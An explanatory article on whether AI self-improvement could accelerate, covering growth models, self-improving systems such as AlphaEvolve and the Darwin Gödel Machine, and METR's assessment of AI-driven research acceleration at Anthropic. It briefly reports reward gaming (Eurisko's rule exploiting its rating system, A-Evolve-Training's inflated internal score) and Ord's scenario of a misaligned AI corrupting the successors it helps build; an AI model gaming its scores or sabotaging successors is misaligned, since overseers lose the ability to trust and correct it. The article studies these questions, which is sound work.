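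Mixing in outside data can keep models from degenerating. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), Zenil originally argued that models degenerate if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. The revised paper by Zenil and colleagues rejects that claim as too strong. In its simplest model, the error still shrinks towards zero if the share of outside data, *α*, doesn't shrink too fast. Each generation moves a fraction *α* of the way from its predecessor's distribution to the true one, so a fraction 1 − *α* of the error remains. If *α* is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the remaining error after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of the original, which is 1% after 99 rounds. If *α* instead falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size.

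All of this assumes that nothing independent selects among the model's outputs. Suppose a model proves a certain kind of theorem in one attempt out of ten. A successor trained on all the attempts will at best succeed equally often. If a proof checker first discards the wrong proofs, the successor will probably do better, even though the model wrote all the training data. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and give the rules of a game and the measured speed of a program as other tests that don't depend on the model's opinion. But if the model never succeeds, the filter leaves nothing to train on. Researchers still disagree about how far this kind of training creates new abilities and how far it only makes existing ones more reliable.

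A model's own judgement is a poor substitute for an outside test. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a 2025 experiment by Bentley DeVilling in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round increased it again. Chuyi Tan and colleagues found that rewarding a model according to its own confidence during training over-rewards the mistakes it is most sure about, and so strengthens them.

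### Can a system improve by thinking alone?

A system could also rewrite its own reasoning methods without training on its outputs. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a response to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argues that this can't produce an intelligence explosion. The paper treats intelligence as partly the ability to predict. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing data, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrives.

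Such a predictor can improve in four ways, and Benthall found a limit on three of them. It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It can calculate them faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It can't improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition whatever bias it didn't learn from data. Better data has no such limit, but a system can't produce it by changing itself and has to interact with whatever it predicts.

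Benthall says the argument isn't decisive, and it has two weaknesses. The first is that the limits may be very far away. No computer comes close to perfect Bayesian reasoning on a hard real problem, so better methods could achieve a great deal with the data a system already has. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of 1,024 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. The list fully determines where the 1 is, which is 10 bits of information. A learner with time to check only half the entries gains 5.5 of those bits on average. With more computing time, it can get the rest without new data. Similarly, recent AI systems have found proofs that followed from long-known axioms.

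The other weakness is the assumption that the system works in isolation. A system that can run experiments, read instruments or rent more computers can get the data and hardware that Benthall's agent lacks. Benthall expected both to become harder to obtain as the system improved, which would slow the process, but that is a claim about the environment and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

The argument does show that AI research requires experiments. For example, current data doesn't settle which of two new training methods will work better in a very large model. A system could narrow the possibilities by thinking, but it would eventually have to train a model and measure the result.

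### Systems that did improve

Four systems show what loops with outside tests have achieved. AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky cited in his reply to Chollet, taught itself to play Go. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A-Evolve-Training, by Zhan Shi, Bing He and colleagues, ran the later stages of another model's training.

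| System | What changed | Reported result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Weights of a Go-playing network | From random play to far above any human | Rules of Go, network design, training method |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Code for particular algorithms | A key calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Problems, starting programs, scoring programs |
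| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Scaffolding: the tools and instructions around a fixed language model | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software | Language model, benchmark, method of selecting agents |
| A-Evolve-Training (2026) | Training data and recipe, and so the weights, of a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry | Objective and range of allowed changes |

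AlphaGo Zero's gains fed back into its training, because a stronger network played better games, which made better training data. But it improved only at Go, not at designing networks or training methods, so once its design had learned what it could, people would have had to provide a new one for it to improve further.

AlphaEvolve's method resembles AM's. A language model proposes changes to a program, a scoring program runs each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Its discoveries have improved Google's data-centre scheduling, chip designs and training of Gemini. Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so the system has helped to build its own successor. Chen, Wang and Qu call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. The feedback is weak, though. Ten successive cuts of 1% would reduce training time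 by less than 10%. Each calculation also has a maximum speed on given hardware, and once it reaches that speed, somebody has to find another calculation to improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to improving the system that makes the improvements. It keeps an archive of coding agents, and in each round it has one of them rewrite its own code, then tests the new version on programming problems. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the test may also get better at rewriting itself. The run ended after 80 rounds, so it doesn't show where the gains would have stopped. But the agents rewrote only the code around the underlying language model, which never changed, and better code can't make up for everything a model lacks.

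Agents are not yet good at every part of this work. Gautam and colleagues, whose results the survey covers, report that instructions written by people raised agents' success rate on one benchmark by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models gave no measurable gain.

A-Evolve-Training is the strongest case in the July 2026 survey. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, ran the training, read the results and decided what to keep, with no person involved. Its entry came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching record highs while the external score stayed the same. The system noticed this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. In Eurisko, by contrast, a rule that exploited the rating system rose to the top until Lenat intervened.

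The system could notice the problem only because it had an external score to compare against, which people had chosen. A high leaderboard rank also doesn't show that the newly trained model would run the next round better than the system that trained it. In other repeated training runs, Jianzhe Lin and colleagues found that models kept their improved behaviour but the process accumulated no knowledge about how to run the next round, so the gains in such cases add up without compounding.

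### Does self-reference set a threshold?

Zhang and colleagues propose that compounding gains require a system to understand itself. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can have more complex descendants. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that above this level complexity can grow explosively. His design for a self-reproducing machine had two parts, the machine itself and a tape describing it.

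Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar threshold, which they call introspection. A system crosses it when it can obtain an adequate description of its own workings, simulate them and use the simulation to choose changes. To show that such programs can exist, they use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. They think current models have only "quasi-introspection". The models monitor some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings or the authority to change them.

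This is a hypothesis based on an analogy, and nobody has a measure of complexity that would locate the threshold. The existence of self-describing programs doesn't show that compounding improvement needs one. Evolution seems to be a counterexample, since a cell copies and follows its genome without simulating what the genome does. An AI agent could also find its description without looking inward, since its weights, training code and data are files that a developer can let it read and edit.

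But being able to read a model's billions of weights is not enough to understand them. Nobody can yet predict from the weights what most changes would do, so developers and their agents have to rely on trial and error. A system that understood itself well could discard bad changes before testing them. Introspection therefore seems more likely to make self-improvement more efficient than to be strictly necessary for it.

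### Why checkable tasks come first

Chen, Wang and Qu rank tests from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, running code and measuring the result, judgements by other AI models, and a model's confidence in its own answer. In the 1,250 papers they collected, self-improvement was generally strongest where the test was most reliable. They present this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. It may partly reflect where researchers choose to work, since experiments are easiest to run when a computer can mark the results.

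A reliable test isn't enough to keep a system improving. Lin also trained models to write code using a genuine pass-or-fail reward, and their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. But without a reliable test, people may not notice that a loop is failing.

Judging research is one of the hard cases. Sy-Tuyen Ho and colleagues tested twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had already rated how sound the work was, and the models were consistently too optimistic. Zhengxin Zhang and colleagues had coding agents carry out whole research projects. Automated reviewers who saw only the finished papers scored the best agent's work about as high as the average human submission. Reviewers who could also examine the code and data found those scores too generous. A self-improvement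 loop trained on reviews of the papers alone would learn to write convincing papers, whether or not the research was sound.

One possible answer is to let the test improve along with the system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Alex Iacob and colleagues described in 2026, develops its agents and their evaluators together. This might keep the test from becoming too easy, but the agents and evaluators could also drift towards the same mistake. Even with a perfect judge of proposals, someone or something would still have to think of questions worth asking and notice when an old one has stopped mattering.

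But AI research is only partly open-ended in this sense. A developer can often check a new training method by training a model with it and measuring what the model can do. Such a test is much harder to fool than a reviewer, but at full scale it can take weeks and a lot of compute. Smaller tests need less compute but can mislead. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned good ideas after trying them on small datasets. A self-improvement loop in AI research could therefore have a sound test for many of its steps and still run slowly, because it has to wait for the results.

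## Under what conditions would self-improvement speed up?

Self-improvement speeds up if each gain in capability speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of further gains slows it down. Nobody knows whether AI research meets this condition, because the available estimates conflict. The minimum time needed for each round of improvement also limits the pace, but progress within that limit could still be very fast.

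### Three possible outcomes

The gains from self-improvement could fade, so that capability grows by a smaller percentage each year. They could stay steady, at the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. Or they could accelerate, with the percentage rising each year. Fading gains can still add up to a lot. A system that improves by 50% in one year, 40% in the next and 30% in the third ends up nearly three times as capable as it began.

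In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated these outcomes with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. The first pile to sustain a reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, reached an average of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. Doubling takes about 1,156 generations of neutrons in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to how long a generation lasts. A self-improvement loop also has a return on each round and a time each round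 takes, though Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky called the three outcomes fizzle, combustion and explosion. In a fizzle, each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. Combustion would resemble the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people reinvested their discoveries. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single system would contribute much of the total growth.

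An essay from the GPT-4 era, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, gives an example of a fizzle. A company spends $10 million a year making widgets, and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the savings are far too small to fund another round.

### Why returns might be high

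In 2010 Chalmers based an argument for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each system could design a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability would increase a hundredfold after 49 rounds. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought their design abilities differed relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

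The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. So the example doesn't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement, or even that design ability rises with intelligence.

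In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort each unit of improvement takes. If recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance halves when intelligence doubles. A system twice as intelligent would then improve four times as fast, because it would supply twice the effort and each unit of improvement would take half as much. In Bostrom's example of this case, which adds a constant effort from people, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows without limit as the eighteenth month approaches.

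The record of computer chips shows rising recalcitrance. Thorstad cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which found that keeping up the pace of improvement in chips took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom had cited the growth of computing capacity as evidence of falling recalcitrance, on the grounds that it had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. He also listed improvements that would be available to an early human-level AI, such as more hardware and more text to learn from. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large or lasting enough for an explosion. Developers have since made both improvements on a vast scale, and neither has been enough on its own.

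Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each further gain in intelligence apparently didn't take exponentially more time. (Yudkowsky calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified".) In a better-known comparison, a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, but humans have science and spacecraft. A fairly modest change in a brain can therefore make an enormous difference to what a species achieves. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could add processors or improve its own algorithms.

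The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. Much of the gap comes from culture, since a person who grew up without access to other people's knowledge would not build a spacecraft either. Natural selection also never favoured chimpanzees for being good at science, so the first species that happened to be good at it could far surpass them. AI developers already measure and train for research ability, so a small change is less likely to produce a similarly large gain. The comparison also concerns how much intelligence achieves, which does not determine how hard it is to design something more intelligent.

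### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of self-improvement start from one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the system's capability, *k* sets the starting pace, and *r* is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA*^(*r* − 1). As *A* rises, this rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays the same if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1.

To see how quickly this happens, we can solve the equation for the time it takes to get from *A* to 2*A*. For any *r* other than 1, the answer is

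*A*^(1 − *r*) × (2^(1 − *r*) − 1) / ((1 − *r*)*k*).

Only the first factor depends on *A*. If we start from 2*A* instead of *A*, that factor is 2^(1 − *r*) times as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
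|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024. At *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would take only about 93 months in total. At that point the curve becomes vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before then, just as exponential growth stops describing a population well once it becomes overcrowded.

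Over a thousandfold gain, the starting pace can matter more than whether growth accelerates. If the first doubling takes a year, the gain takes nearly six years even at *r* = 1.2, where growth accelerates. If the first doubling takes one month, the same gain takes only about 20 months even at *r* = 0.8, where growth slows.

### When AI does the research

The growth exponent depends on how research turns effort into progress. Ord and several others start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

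d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding, since researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, doubling *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^*β*.

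If the number of researchers never changes, the growth exponent is 1 − *β*. Because this is below 1, growth slows. Economies have avoided this by adding researchers. If their number grows at a steady rate *g*, technology eventually grows at the steady rate *λg*/*β*. As long as growth in the research workforce determines the rate of progress, Jones's model produces steady growth without an oddly exact law of diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky argued in 2008 would be necessary.

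This changes when AI systems do the research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed stock of compute, *C*, and let *A* measure how efficiently their software uses that compute. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

The growth exponent is therefore *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Gains accelerate if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. For instance, if *λ* = 0.6, then *β* = 0.4 gives the table's *r* = 1.2, and *β* = 0.8 gives its *r* = 0.8.

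Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find is about *β*. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble as human ones, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

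He is probably right, but this shows only that *β* is greater than zero, and gains fade only if *β* is also greater than *λ*. Computer chips, one of Thorstad's leading examples, illustrate the difference. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold, or by about four doublings. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity, even though ideas were getting harder to find. If better chips had automatically provided proportionately more researchers, progress would have accelerated. It didn't, because people did the research and their number grew much more slowly than chip capacity.

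### Estimates for AI software

The returns ratio, *λ*/*β*, is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which considers whether better software could make AI progress accelerate without more compute. They also call this ratio *r*, which is confusing because it differs from the growth exponent. Both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so the ratio determines whether gains accelerate, but it doesn't determine how sharply. If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If *λ* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1, so each doubling takes 7% less time than the last.

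Eth and Davidson judged that the ratio for AI software was probably above 1, which would make a software-only explosion plausible once AI could fully automate AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treated any ratio from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, with 1.2 in the middle, and combined this range with guesses about the initial boost from automation and how far software can still improve. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time.

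These percentages are rough guesses. One commenter on the LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses from five AI lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes.

Researchers at Epoch AI have tried to measure the ratio from data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1, with language models highest, but all three were very uncertain. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they give imply a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

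Both methods leave out some of the effort behind the progress. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, and companies such as OpenAI also learn from academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so counting it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimated ratio. However, Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI provides more researchers but no more compute for their experiments, the effective ratio is only a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1.

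Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that researchers seldom have frequent measurements of software progress over time. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as randomly giving researchers at a lab different amounts of compute and seeing how much this changes what they discover. Until somebody runs such experiments, the evidence is compatible with both fading and accelerating gains.

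### Bottlenecks, physical limits and short records

Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in a research project becomes instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times as fast, though that would still be a huge change. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a partial reply. An intelligent system can look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium can't respond when someone inserts a rod that absorbs neutrons. The system could move its effort to the remaining tenth of the work, or find a research method that needs less of it. But human researchers do this too, and bottlenecks have still slowed them down, so the reply shows only that a bottleneck need not be permanent.

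Physical limits are a further obstacle. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat if they draw too much power. These limits imply that growth must end, but it need not end near human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than one of the chips that AI companies use for training, so physics allows much more efficient thinking than today's hardware does.

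Growth could also stop well below the physical limits. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might use compute much less efficiently than another kind of system, and that developers might lack data on skills that people find hard to put into words. Different starting systems could therefore stop improving at different levels of capability.

Thorstad also argues that a period of fast growth is poor evidence about later growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to historical world population that became infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off this century. Ord's analysis supports Thorstad, because whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave over the whole range of capability, and no measurement over part of that range can settle it.

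But this applies to pessimists about growth as well as optimists. Four decades of falling research productivity in chips don't show how returns will behave in AI software, particularly once AI does the research. Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion, because long periods of accelerating growth are rare. That is fair for the claim he criticises, in which growth continues until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. A burst of only a few doublings would be less extraordinary and would need less evidence, but it could still be dangerous.

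### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, but a model's work on its successor has its full effect only when the successor is ready. Ord calls the time from one model to its successor the generation time, and argues that earlier growth models neglected it.

If every round of self-improvement takes three months, only a finite number of rounds can fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is always finite, however large the gains are. For example, if capability started at 10 and was squared in every round, it would go to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. That is faster than any exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

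A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they will need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

A singularity requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough that their total length stays finite, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the *n*th 12/*n*. A hundred rounds then take about 62 months and ten thousand take about 117. The total grows slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity.

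Ord's theorem states exactly what is needed. If *T*ₙ is the time the *n*th round takes, there is a singularity if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …

adds up to a finite number, and capability eventually passes every level as the rounds continue. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same amount in every round is enough. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord gives an extreme comparison. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01, there is one even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

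In practice, generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better method of pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite the scaffolding around a model in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors, but didn't expect the speed-up to continue indefinitely.

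Growth can be very fast even if each generation takes a minimum time. Suppose that minimum is three months and each round doubles capability. If every round takes the minimum time, capability grows 16-fold a year, and ten doublings take 30 months, less than half the time they take at *r* = 1.2 in the table. If each doubling at *r* = 1.2 takes one round, the eleventh reaches this three-month minimum, and after that growth can't accelerate unless each round more than doubles capability.

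Ord thinks something like this is plausible for a real intelligence explosion. Progress would begin at the exponential pace of human research, accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a faster exponential pace once they could get no shorter, and then level off. A rise in monthly growth from 10% to 20% to 30% would therefore show that progress was accelerating, but not that a singularity was coming. Even if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month, capability would still be finite on every date. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, because these could show how much further progress can accelerate.

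### Danger without a singularity

Ruling out a singularity doesn't make self-improvement safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year. In the example with three-month rounds, AI would become 16 times as capable while a government spent a year passing a law.

Safety research and public debate might not speed up as much as AI development. If each new model were a much bigger step than the last, developers would also have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before they faced very powerful ones. Ord adds that a single misaligned AI that helps build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them, and that a lead of a few months would become a larger gap in capability.

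None of these dangers requires gains to accelerate for long, or even at all. In the example where the first doubling took one month, gains faded from the start but still produced a thousandfold increase in 20 months. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and do much less to rule out a few years of very rapid progress. He notes, though, that slower growth would give people more time to react and rivals more time to compete.

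### More researchers or better ones?

In the model that gives *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, growth in efficiency adds more AI researchers but doesn't make them cleverer. Ord says such models describe an "efficiency explosion" and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

The difference matters because adding workers doesn't solve some problems. Ho and Whitfill write that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Copies of a better model also tend to have similar ideas, which would lower *λ*. Even unlimited researchers would have to wait for some experiments to finish before designing the next ones. Jones's model has no such limit, so it can greatly overestimate how much a sudden increase in researchers would achieve.

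Ord still regards efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AIs doing research could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more. This argument works only if the first such AIs are good enough at research to make AI more intelligent. A model that was excellent at writing code but poor at choosing research questions might greatly reduce the compute it needs to run without getting better at choosing questions.

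Growth in intelligence is also hard to measure because intelligence has no agreed unit. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in compute would raise it by only a constant amount each year.

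But the result for chess and Go depends on the choice of scale. Players' strength in these games is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description. Thorstad's broader point still holds. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Likewise, a thousandfold gain in efficiency need not be a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

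Some measures can even become infinite without a dramatic change in a system's abilities. A system that succeeds at 90% of its tasks fails on average once in ten, and one that succeeds at 99% fails once in a hundred. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord thinks this applies to "time horizon", a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite time horizon could still be bad at learning from a few examples, coming up with original ideas, or doing open-ended work.

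## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what could hold it back?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. AI is probably responsible for most of that change. But outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and one doubling of the pace doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating. Experiments are most likely to limit the speedup, because they take time and compute however quickly the researchers think.

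### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. Anthropic declined a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

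The METR team had thought a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. A big change of pace would normally require a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the data, most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

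That estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence they saw. The benchmark scores alone give 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The interval covers statistical error in fitting the trend, but not the possibility that the benchmarks mismeasure progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but its compute had also been growing during the earlier period. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times its original level, and AI then multiplied that by roughly 1.7.

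People still ran the research. Employees told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and METR found no case where AI alone had made a highly significant contribution to the most important stages of training. But there were signs that this would soon change. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Anthropic's own figures show that the share of the company's research work Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

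### How the index works

To compare models over time, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once, so models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 1, raising the score from 50% to 90% takes another 2.2 points of ability, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes slightly more, 2.4 points.

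Anthropic's version covers hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't recalculate it. "Twice as fast" means the index gained about twice as many points a year. That is twice the progress only if a point represents the same improvement at every level of ability, which the fitting method doesn't guarantee.

The index also focuses on verifiable tasks, which is one reason METR gives that its estimate could be too high. Another reason is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast.

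The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez reports that METR found mathematics scores weren't improving much faster than before, even while AI was solving some of the field's most famous problems. A test can't show much improvement once models answer nearly all its questions correctly, so the scores may not reflect some of the gains.

### A faster trend or a single jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord calculates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this jump.

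An earlier analysis by Anthropic shows the kind of pattern Ord has in mind. Before Mythos, the index had risen by about 13.6 points a year. A preview version of Mythos was 5.8 points above that line, a jump equal to about five months of progress. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old line. Two models were not enough to tell whether Anthropic had moved to a faster trend or had just trained one unusually large model.

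Ord's reading is consistent with METR's finding about compute. A company's spending on training can grow steadily over several years but affect its models in a few big steps, each of which looks like an acceleration for a while.

Later models give a better test, because a one-off jump would not make them keep improving at a faster rate. METR had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is some evidence for a faster trend, but it comes from only three models from one company over a few months.

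METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. Most versions gave a figure near two. Lorica (2026) gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR did say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but this will reassure only readers who trust METR's judgement.

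### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That concern is reasonable if the evidence describes particular research methods. But the redactions also leave the public with the least information about what would help predict the next few years.

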